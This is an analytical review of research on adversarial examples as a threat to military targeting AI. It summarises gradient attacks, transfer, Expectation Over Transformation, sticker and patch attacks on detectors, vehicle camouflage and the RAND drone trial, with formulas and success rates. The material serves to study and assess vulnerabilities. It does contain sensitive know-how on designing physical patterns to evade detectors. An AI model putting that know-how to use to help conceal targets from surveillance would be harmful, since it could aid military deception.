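# Adversarial examples as a threat to military AI: what researchers have shown and what they dispute

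## What adversarial examples are and what is in dispute

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns images. An attacker alters a photograph, often too slightly for a person to notice, and a model that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy, frequently with high confidence. Researchers described the effect in neural networks in 2013. By 2016 they had also made physical adversarial examples, which are real objects with print, paint or stickers that cause a model to make errors when its sensor captures them. Well-known cases from 2017 include a stop sign with stickers and a 3D-printed turtle.

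Armed forces use the same family of models to identify vehicles and people in imagery. An opponent might therefore use adversarial examples to hide a launcher from a targeting system, or to make the system report one that is not there. Security and machine-learning researchers disagree about how strongly the published results support this concern, and much of the disagreement is about how a working weapon system differs from a single model.

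### How small changes add up

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three if the image is in colour). An image model multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. A neural network does this in many layers, with a simple non-linear step between them, and ends with a score for each label it can give. It outputs the label with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores are right on a large collection of labelled images. A classifier gives one label to the whole image, while a detector finds objects within a scene and labels each.

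A one-layer model is enough to show the weakness. Suppose the model outputs "vehicle" when its score is above zero and "background" when it is below. The image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and each pixel has a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. A picture of a vehicle scores +1. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 2.0, from +1 to −1, and the label changes to "background". No pixel's brightness changes by more than 2% of its range, or about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

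*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) puts this in general form. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the average size of a weight is m and there are n pixels, the score can change by ε × m × n. This total grows with the size of the image, even though the limit on each pixel stays fixed. Random noise changes the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. In the toy case, moving each pixel up or down by 0.02 at random would typically change the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore cope well with sensor noise of a given size and still fail against a chosen change of the same size.

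For a real network the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, a list of how steeply the model's error rises as each pixel changes, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error. With this recipe Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misread 89.4% of altered handwritten digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%. (Their ε was a quarter of the brightness range, which is large, though people could still read the digits.)

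Their explanation, that networks fail because they behave almost linearly, has held up less well than their method for making adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found many bends in the network's response between an image and its adversarial copy, more than in a random direction. The toy case shows why many small changes can matter, but it does not settle why deep networks are so easy to fool. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They looked at the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one label, such as "cat". For a standard network on tiny colour images, that set spreads over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class by the same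 measure. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image, so a small change to any picture of a dog can make the network label it "cat". Across 18 networks, robustness rose as this dimension fell. The correlation fits the explanation but does not establish which causes the other.

### What the attacker knows and wants

The attacker in the toy case knew every weight. An attack designed with full knowledge of the target model is called a white-box attack, while one designed without access to the inside of the model is called a black-box attack. A black-box attacker can rely on transfer, which occurs when an attack built on one model also succeeds against another. The attacker trains a substitute on similar data, or on the target's own answers to test inputs, then runs a white-box attack on the substitute and hopes that it also works on the target.

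Adversarial examples sometimes transfer very well from one model to another. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94% against classification systems from Amazon and Google, after only 800 queries to the target model. But an opponent cannot normally send 800 test images to an enemy drone and read the labels, and without such queries the results vary widely. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the share of adversarial examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. With a range that wide, it is hard to predict how well an attack will transfer without measuring it on the particular pair of models.

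This uncertainty also appears in official assessments. In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force judged that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against deployed systems, because ordinary cyber defences would keep the opponent out. In the same chapter, the committee acknowledged that such attacks may still succeed if they are developed on a more accessible model and transfer to the deployed one.

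Attackers also differ in the error they want to cause. In targeted misclassification, the model gives a particular wrong label that the attacker chose, which is harder to achieve than just any wrong label. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two further aims against detectors. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not. Either may use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that the attacker places on or near an object. Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because, as *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) points out, a detector processes an entire scene and can make many predictions about it. The attacker therefore has to influence whether the detector registers an object at all, as well as what label it gives.

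Poisoning is a different threat, in which the attacker tampers with the data the model learns from. An adversarial example leaves the model unchanged and alters only the input it receives in use, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes as "evasion". Poisoning requires access to the training data, perhaps years before a battle, while a physical adversarial example requires only something in front of the sensor. The dispute over targeting systems is about evasion attacks.

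### From one model to a targeting chain

In use, an image model is one component among several. In a simplified machine-aided targeting chain, a sensor such as a drone's camera sends frames to a detector, which marks and labels the objects in each frame. Software called a tracker then links the marks that belong to the same object across frames. Sensor fusion combines the outputs of several sensors or models, such as a camera and a radar, into one decision. Finally, a person decides whether to act, or the weapon acts by itself. Lohn's *Hacking AI* (2020) sketches a similar chain for self-driving cars.

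Any later stage of the system can undo an error made by the detector. Zhao and colleagues stress that a practical attack has to fool the detector in most frames of a video, not just one or a few, while distance, angle and light keep changing. Suppose a patch hides a vehicle in 90% of frames. If success in each frame were independent, the chance of hiding the vehicle through all 30 frames of one second would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. The true figure could be much higher because real frames are far from independent, and a patch that works from one angle will probably still work a thirtieth of a second later. One stray detection also may not reveal the vehicle, since a tracker may require several before it registers an object. The success rate per frame can still differ from the rate per engagement, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two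 it measures.

Whether adding sensors makes a system safer from adversarial examples depends on how the system combines their outputs. If it reports an object when either the camera or the radar detects one, an attacker must fool both sensors to hide a real object but only one to make a false object appear. If it reports an object only when both detect one, the attacker can hide a real object by fooling either sensor but must fool both to make a false one appear.

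The operator at the end of the chain can also look at the picture and reject a false report, but if the detector misses a vehicle, the operator has nothing to check unless someone is also watching the raw video. The National Academies committee concluded that the effect of adversarial attacks on people and AI working together is not well understood. It also warned that the way engineers connect a model to the rest of a system can increase the opportunities for attack as well as reduce them. An attack that fools one model therefore may not fool the whole system, but the rest of the system is not guaranteed to stop it.

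### Adversarial training and the state of defences

The obvious remedy is to build a model that does not fail in the first place, and the leading method is adversarial training: make adversarial examples during training and teach the model the right label for them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

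$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f the model with weights θ, and L the error. The inner part finds the change δ that increases the error most while moving no pixel by more than ε. The outer part then adjusts the weights to minimize this worst-case error, averaged over the training images. The inner search usually takes ten steps for each image, so a round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

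Adversarial training does help. Goodfellow and colleagues' early version cut their network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The usual benchmark today is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each model against a fixed set of four strong attacks. Its track with the most models uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined labelled 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly and 0% under attack. The most robust model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The 75.28% figure is an upper limit, since a stronger attack may find changes that the four missed.

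After a decade of work, the best defended model still fails on about a quarter of very simple pictures. More computing power will not easily close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose best model reached 74%, fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robustness levels off near 90%. People also scored about 90% on the altered images in a small test, because some of the changes make a horse no longer look like a horse. A fair target is therefore nearer 90% than 100%, but the team estimated that reaching it with current methods would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

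Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of ordinary photographs, Bunzel found that the ten most robust models average 77.94% accuracy on such images, about 13 points below the best standard model. Part of that gap comes from weaker designs, but the 30 robust ImageNet models still average 8.5 points below standard models of the same design. An army that adopted a robust model would accept more errors in daily use in exchange for protection against an attack that might never come.

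Other defences, such as filters that clean up images or detectors that flag suspicious ones, have mostly done worse. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) observes that most proposed defences soon turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete tests. Defenders show that known attacks fail, and attackers who know about the defence then design new attacks to get around it. Certified defences avoid this problem by giving a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only changes below a fixed size. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, and that new discoveries may defeat many countermeasures.

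The situation has not improved much since then. In *Position*, a paper from a leading 2026 machine-learning conference, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, and argue that the field's newer problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They also note a more hopeful interpretation, that the work looks harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. Both points have some force for targeting systems. A missed tank is a clear error, far easier to define than a harmful chatbot answer, but someone painting a tank does not have to keep each pixel change below 8/255.

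Benchmark scores do not measure how often a painted vehicle would escape detection, because a benchmark attacker and someone painting a vehicle face different constraints. The benchmark attacker controls every pixel exactly but may change each one only slightly. The painter can make changes as conspicuous as he likes, but they have to work despite printing, weather, distance and an unknown camera. The scores do show that the models themselves are still not robust, so anyone who doubts the threat has to argue from the physical conditions, the attacker's limited knowledge or the rest of the chain.

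### The claim in dispute

Nobody in this debate denies that adversarial examples exist or that some of them work on real objects. The dispute is over whether an opponent can use physical adversarial examples to reliably fool fielded targeting systems. "Reliably" means repeatedly, under viewing conditions the other side chooses, including the altitude, angle, time of day and often the sensor. "Fielded" means the whole system in use, including its tracker, sensor fusion and operators, rather than a model tested on a researcher's computer. The claim includes no specific success rate, and a sensible one would depend on the purpose. A cheap decoy that draws one missile in five may be worth its price, but a crew relying on a patch for its survival needs a much higher success rate.

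Researchers have plenty of evidence about models but little about fielded systems. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) summarised a workshop of specialists from industry, universities and government. They wrote that many attacks are still studied mainly in laboratory settings and that vulnerabilities in deployed systems are not fully understood. They still expected attacks to become more frequent.

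The academic teams that build physical attacks, including Zhao and colleagues, treat the laboratory results as a serious warning, as do security analysts such as Lohn, then writing for a policy centre at Georgetown University. The doubters include computer-vision researchers who questioned whether results on classifiers carry over to detectors, and analysts at RAND, an American policy research institute. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on whole commercial products.

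## Controlled experiments on research models: the stop sign, the turtle and the dispute over detectors

By 2017 researchers knew that a classifier that mislabelled an adversarial image often mislabelled a phone photograph of the printed image too. But the experimenters had held the phone close and nearly square to the page, while a camera on a car or drone records objects from changing distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested whether the errors persist as distance and angle change.

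### Printed signs at two distances

The team took the first 100 of 180 stop-sign photographs and altered them with three standard methods to make YOLO, a fast and widely used detector, miss the sign. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which for such small prints is like viewing a real sign from a few metres away. At 0.5 metres, the most effective method cut YOLO's detection rate from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, it cut the rate only from 28% to 27%, because the camera could no longer resolve the fine pattern. YOLO also missed most of the unaltered prints at that distance, so the attack had fewer detections to prevent.

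Distance did not always weaken the attack. A coarser pattern, designed to fool a sign classifier and tested on only 30 signs, cut recognition from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Each pattern seemed to work only over a limited range of distances.

The team also fixed large prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly identified it as a stop sign in all the others, so a car that relied on the majority of recent frames would still have stopped. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build an adversarial example that keeps working as the view changes. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be a curiosity.

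They acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was not ideal, since it tried to disturb the detector's whole output instead of just the score for "stop sign". A bigger limitation is that all three methods optimise the pattern for one fixed image, so their failure is only weak evidence about methods that optimise it for several views.

### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built such a method and called it Expectation Over Transformation. Instead of asking which change fools the classifier in one picture, it asks which change does best on average over many simulated pictures. For an object with surface colours x, the attacker looks for altered colours x′ that solve

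$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\big]$$

Here t is one possible view of the object, with a particular angle, distance and lighting, and T is the range of views the attacker wants to cover. The classifier receives the picture t(x′), and P is the probability it gives to y*, the label the attacker chose. 𝔼 is an average over views drawn from T. Because the logarithm drops steeply as P approaches zero, any view in which the attack fails completely lowers that average sharply. The second half of the formula measures how different the altered object looks from the original in the same view, and λ sets how much weight that difference gets.

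The program cannot average over every possible view, so it draws a batch of 40, renders the object in each and computes a gradient for each rendering. It uses the average of these gradients to adjust the object's colours, then repeats the process. This favours colour changes that help the attack from most views, because a change that helps from the left but hurts from the right largely cancels out in the average.

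In simulation, the method produced the chosen wrong label in 83.4% of views, averaged over 200 combinations of object and target label. The team then made two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, on a colour 3D printer, widening T to include camera noise and the printer's colour errors. They attacked InceptionV3, a standard classifier for ordinary photographs, with full access to the model. They took 100 photos of each object from many sides. InceptionV3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of them, gave another wrong label in 16% and was right in 2%. For the baseball, whose target label was "espresso", the figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. InceptionV3 labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

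The team drew both target labels at random, so "rifle" has no military significance here. The random choice makes the result more impressive, because the team did not pick a label that the classifier already confused with turtles. Many of the other errors were labels close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster".

The turtle experiment gives stronger evidence about viewing angle than about distance. The experimenters walked around the objects, moving the camera up and down. The simulated views used to design the pattern covered only a narrow range of distances, with the farthest 20% farther away than the nearest, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance. The method is not guaranteed to work outside the simulated range, and a wider range generally requires a more visible change.

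### Stickers on a real stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, covered a much wider range of distances. Their method also averages over views, but many of the views are real photographs of the sign, because simulation can miss physical effects. They also restricted where the pattern could go and which colours it could use:

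$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\|M\cdot\delta\|_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS}(M\cdot\delta)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)$$

The change in colour is δ, and M is a mask that is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. The first term keeps the change small. The second is a non-printability score. For each colour in the sticker, the program multiplies together its distances from all the colours the printer can produce, so the product is zero if the colour matches any of them. In the last term, x_i is one of the photographs, T_i warps the sticker to fit the sign in it, and J is small when the classifier f gives the target label y*. To place the mask, the team first let the program alter the whole sign under a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few spots, then shaped the stickers to cover those spots.

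They tested the stickers in two stages. In the first, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the second, they mounted a smartphone on a car, started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, then classified every tenth frame.

Black and white stickers resembling abstract art made the first classifier, trained on American road signs, classify the stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 stationary settings and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from the car. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, classified it as "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the stationary settings and 87.5% of the frames. Some of the margins were narrow. In one stationary setting, the first classifier assigned 37% confidence to the speed limit and 31% to the stop sign. Stickers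 that looked like ordinary graffiti were less effective, producing the target label in 10 of 15 settings.

These are high rates over realistic distances, but the team had trained both classifiers themselves and knew every weight. They also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, so that it filled the frame as it had in the images used to design the attack. With looser, pseudo-random crops, targeted success fell to an average of 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second. The classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants a car not to stop. But a car would have to crop its images automatically, and the next dispute was about that step.

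### Do the attacks work on detectors?

In October 2017 Lu, Sibai and colleagues, who also wrote the July paper, ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the Eykholt team's own photographs and videos. They reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that both detectors found the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues argued that cropping by hand does the hardest part of a detector's job, which is finding the sign. A detector's box is never quite accurate, so the sign appears shifted and rescaled inside it, and an adversarial pattern has to work at all those positions and sizes. A tight crop, resized to a standard 32 by 32 pixels, removes most of that variation. It also removes the background, which a detector can use. They claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled a detector,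 not that detectors were immune.

The stickers may have failed in their test because detectors are inherently harder to fool, or because nobody had yet designed stickers for a detector. The Eykholt team had designed the stickers against two small classifiers, so running them on YOLO also tested whether they would transfer to a very different model.

Separating the two required attacking a detector directly, and by December the Illinois group had done so themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) searched for patterns that lowered Faster R-CNN's highest "stop sign" score per frame, averaged over frames from videos of stop signs. When they pasted three such patterns into images digitally, the detector found the sign in only 12 of 260. When they printed the patterns on real signs, two of the three had no clear effect. Faster R-CNN found those signs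 in 65% and 43% of video frames, compared with 58% and 48% for ordinary signs nearby. The third pattern, which was far more extreme, did work. The detector found that sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for an ordinary one. Because the ordinary signs were smaller and therefore harder to detect, the comparison probably understates the effect. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed even digitally.

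The Eykholt group also extended its stickers to YOLO that December and gave a fuller account the following year. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* targets YOLO v2, which divides an image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each. The attack repeatedly finds the highest "stop sign" probability among all 1,805 boxes and lowers it, while the program moves and rotates the sign so that the pattern works in any cell. The group tested a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, filming from 30 feet (9 metres) away until the sign left the picture. It then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to measure how well the attack transferred. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign.

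| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in most frames, so the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had relied on in July would probably fail with that detector, though it would probably still find the sign with Faster R-CNN. The transfer figures may overstate the attack's success, because they count every missed frame as a success and include no comparison with an unaltered sign. In the Illinois group's experiment, Faster R-CNN missed an ordinary sign in 26% of frames, although over different distances. Some of the 18.9% for stickers could therefore be ordinary misses.

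The group also tried an appearing attack, which makes a detector find objects that are not there. With several copies of a printed sticker on a wall and a cupboard, YOLO v2 detected nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The group filmed from within 10 feet and called these results preliminary.

These experiments answered the question raised in 2017 by showing that a printed object can fool a detector over a range of views if the attacker designs it against that detector and accepts a conspicuous pattern. *ShapeShifter* (2018) supports this with an attack designed against the detector Faster R-CNN, which changed the sign in ways a person would probably notice.

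Another objection is that an attacker would have no reason to use an adversarial pattern. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down takes far less skill, and that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The obvious military equivalent is a camouflage net, which hides a parked vehicle from people as well as from software. An adversarial pattern is worth the trouble only where a net is unsuitable, perhaps on a vehicle that has to keep moving or on a decoy meant to attract attention.

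### From signs to vehicles

The cameras in these tests came within a few metres of a flat stop sign, whereas a military vehicle has many sides and a drone may see it from tens of metres up. More recent laboratory work has used vehicles, mostly in simulation.

Some of the simulated results are very strong. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) covered a whole car with an adversarial pattern in a driving simulator. They scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many of the cars a detector finds with how many of its reports are right. The pattern cut the score of YOLOv3, the detector they designed it against, from 90.17 to 2.16. It also worked well against five other detectors, whose scores fell from between 90 and 98 on the plain car to between 6 and 28. However, the simulated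 camera was only 5 to 15 metres away. When the team put printed versions on 1:24 scale models, fooling the detectors was harder than in the simulation, especially from low angles. Low angles were also harder in the simulation, because the pattern does not cover the tyres, which stay visible.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents patterns for defence use that have a fixed palette and are close to current camouflage designs. The paper states that it does not claim physical stealth.

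The most careful comparison of simulated and physical success reports much weaker results. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed a two-metre decal for the top of a vehicle, as seen by a drone 19 to 63 metres up. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which colours their printer could produce, and used only those in the design. They also tested an ordinary decal of the same size, a control that most earlier studies lack.

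Over all viewing angles in the simulation, the four detectors missed between 2.9% and 6.8% of the vehicles they had previously found when the vehicles carried the adversarial decal, and between 1.1% and 4.9% when they carried the ordinary decal used as a control. The adversarial pattern itself never added more than 2.6 percentage points. Models that label every pixel of an image were easier to fool, one of them in 77% of cases, but the attack was much less effective from greater heights. For another of these models, with the camera almost directly overhead, the success rate fell from 69% at 19 to 30 metres to under 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

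For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without the decal, at distances scaled to match the drone's height. The decal never hid the vehicle in the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, but it succeeded once at closer range. Zero successes in 21 pairs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13.3% (at 95% confidence), and the simulated rate for near-overhead views was 12.1%, so the test cannot show that the decal works worse in reality than in simulation. The test rules out even less than the 13.3% bound implies, because the 21 pairs came from only seven independent camera positions. If each position counts as a single trial, the same calculation allows a rate of up to about 35%.

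Much of the difference between these results and those of Liang and colleagues probably comes from coverage and distance. One team repainted a whole car and viewed it from nearby, while the other added a decal and viewed it from high above. For an army, a decal is cheaper and the high view is closer to what a drone sees, but in that setup the attack on detectors was weak even before anyone printed the decal.

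In all the successful attacks, from the turtle to the repainted car, the researchers chose a model, designed a pattern against it and then scored the model's output image by image. This is a sound way to test whether the weakness survives printing and changes of view, and it clearly does. But an opponent facing a real drone can neither choose the model nor inspect it, and none of these experiments included the rest of the targeting chain. The transfer tests come closest to the opponent's situation, and their outdoor success rates ranged from 18.9% to 40.2% of frames on a stop sign a few metres away. Estimating an opponent's chances requires tests closer to real use, such as RAND's drone trial and the tests of commercial cars.

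## Threat analyses and a field trial for military use: Lohn's Hacking AI and RAND's reply

Lohn wrote *Hacking AI* in December 2020 for American policymakers deciding where the armed forces could safely use machine learning. Two years later, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues published a RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, in which they tested adversarial patches outdoors on a Jeep filmed from a drone. They judged that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. Lohn was one of the study's seven authors. The study does not cite *Hacking AI* but is in effect a reply to it, and the two agree on more than their conclusions suggest.

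### Lohn's argument

Lohn argued that attacks on machine learning are easy to carry out, that every model is vulnerable to some of them and that defences against them fail.

To show how easy an attack can be, Lohn took a photograph of Healy Hall at Georgetown University. MobileNetV2, a common image classifier, labelled it "castle" with 85.8% confidence, a fair result for a model that has no label for universities. After a program made many small changes to the pixels, which a person would hardly notice, the classifier labelled it "triceratops" with 99.9% confidence. Lohn made many versions of the attack in one afternoon, and each took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

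The attack was so quick because Lohn had an exact copy of the model he was attacking and did not have to train one. He compared this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against similar drones. An opponent without a crashed drone might break into the manufacturer's network, or build a similar model and rely on the attack transferring to the original. Lohn thought the altered picture had a good chance of fooling other classifiers too, though making them answer "triceratops" specifically would be harder.

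An opponent who recovered the crashed drone would know the model as well as Lohn did, but would not have the same control over the image. Lohn's program edited the image file and passed it directly to the classifier.

Lohn compared the weakness to a hardware flaw, which is much harder to fix than a software bug, and noted that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack. Defences have improved only slowly since then, which supports his view.

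Lohn advised armed forces to weigh the risk of machine learning in each case rather than give it up, since other systems have vulnerabilities too. He expected robustness to come mainly from the system around the model, and gave the example of the stop sign altered with stickers. A car whose classifier reads the sign as a speed limit crashes only if it then drives into a busy junction. It can avoid the crash if it also expects stop signs at junctions, detects crossing traffic with a laser and notices other cars stopping. Lohn warned that attackers may still defeat several components, or find a single one on which everything depends. He also conceded that getting an attack in front of its victim and making it cause the intended harm would be harder in some cases than in others, but *Hacking AI* does not test how hard either step is.

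### Would an opponent use something simpler?

In 2018 *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Gilmer and colleagues at Google and Princeton, had already questioned whether real attackers would behave as researchers assumed. It mainly criticised the many papers that propose defences against changes too small to notice. The researchers looked for a real product or system whose attackers would have to keep their changes that small, and found none. Spammers, malware writers and people who stream pirated boxing matches can make changes as large as they like, as long as the advert is readable, the malware runs and viewers can follow the fight.

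This criticism does not apply to a large, garish patch on a vehicle, but such a patch still has to compete with cruder methods.

Zhang and colleagues compared sophisticated and crude attacks on recorded speech. Without interference, a program correctly identified the speaker in 82% of Mandarin recordings on average. Faint adversarial noise lowered this to 70%, plain white noise to 56%, and a reduced sampling rate, which requires no knowledge of the model, to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the team had designed the adversarial noise to fool transcription software, which it did every time when the audio stayed a digital file. But when the team played the audio into a microphone and sent it by radio, ordinary noise ruined the effect.

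### The Jeep in the desert

For the outdoor trial, Zhang and colleagues imagined the US military searching for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications. Software would combine the results, and people would check whatever it reported. The team set aside attacks that alter images inside American computers, since an opponent with that access could do worse damage. The enemy would therefore have to use something the sensors could detect, such as paint, stickers or reflectors.

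The team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a professional photographer filmed it from a drone at heights of 0 to 400 feet (122 metres). In some runs, the team placed printed patches on the Jeep or on the ground along its route. They ran the footage through three Faster R-CNN detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead images. The attacks were white-box, and the team designed one patch to tolerate changes in size.

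When the team added the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models. The printed patches stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly. Even at 100 feet, the detectors in the published examples still found the Jeep, though they marked it as two objects.

The result is consistent with the later finding by Shrestha and colleagues that a decal's effect fades with height, but it is weak evidence. The report gives no success rate for the printed patches at any altitude. None of the models had a "Jeep" label, and one often classified the Jeep as a building. The digital test also used images from the datasets the models were trained on, so the difference between the digital and desert results reflects unfamiliar scenery as well as printing and distance.

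The team inferred that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take patches at least the size of football fields, which rules out hiding moving vehicles. This estimate depends heavily on the camera, because a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills. A longer lens increases that number, so a camera that shows a vehicle in detail from far away will show its patch in detail too. To counter patches, the team proposes using a detector that recognises vehicles at the smallest possible size, or running several at different scales and combining their results. Either might work, but the report describes no test of them, and a detector with only a few pixels to work from will also perform worse in ordinary use.

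### Radar and the value of retraining

Paint does not affect radar in the same way, so the team simulated a cheap, one-foot-wide metal reflector on each vehicle in a set of radar images. The reflectors cut the detector's mean average precision, a detection score averaged over the vehicle types, from 57 to 32. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back up to 56.

This supports one of RAND's more reassuring arguments, that an opponent can use such an attack only until the defender discovers it. The report estimates that developing a software update takes days to weeks and distributing it takes hours. Gilmer and colleagues make the related point that an attacker who has to commit first gives the defender something fixed to learn from. This applies to an army that has already painted its vehicles.

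The defender still has to notice the attack. Radar reflectors show up as bright spots, but a patch that hides a vehicle from a camera leaves no detection to investigate. Zhang and colleagues accept that discovery may depend on luck. Retraining against one pattern may also not help against the next. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) describes existing defences as vulnerable to patches unlike those they were built for, and *IPG* (2025) calls comprehensive protection against patches "an elusive goal". An attacker may not even need a separate pattern for each defence, as the title of *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) indicates.

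### How much the attacker has to know

RAND also says in its summary that these attacks are hard to design because they require so much knowledge of the target. The report's experiment only weakly supports this. The team trained a small classifier on the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10 and attacked it with the one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The classifier was right on 73% of unaltered images.

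| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and model design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Model design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%, so an attacker who knew almost nothing did nearly as much damage as one who knew everything. Zhang and colleagues note that either attack would be enough to disrupt operations. When they blurred the less-informed attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

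The conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who could alter every pixel digitally. The team also acknowledges that, because CIFAR-10 is so uniform, the attacker's substitute model may have closely resembled the target. Transfer between two detectors was much weaker in the outdoor stop-sign tests, so secrecy probably protects better against physical patches than this table implies. But in the desert, the patches failed above 100 feet even though the team knew every weight, so lack of knowledge cannot explain that result. The physical obstacle is therefore the better supported of RAND's two reasons for doubt.

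### From frames to seconds

RAND's case against patches on moving vehicles includes a calculation for a patch that hides a vehicle in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the vehicle in 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 frames a second, or once every 3.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues consider this enough for a clever algorithm to track the vehicle accurately. An endnote states their assumption that errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

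Neighbouring frames are far from independent. Suppose viewing conditions persist for ten seconds at a time, and the patch fails in 1% of these ten-second blocks. It still hides the vehicle in 99% of frames, but the detector now finds the vehicle in only one block about every 17 minutes. Over a five-minute drive, independent errors would produce about 90 correct detections, whereas with ten-second blocks the vehicle has a 74% chance (0.99 to the power of 30) of finishing without any.

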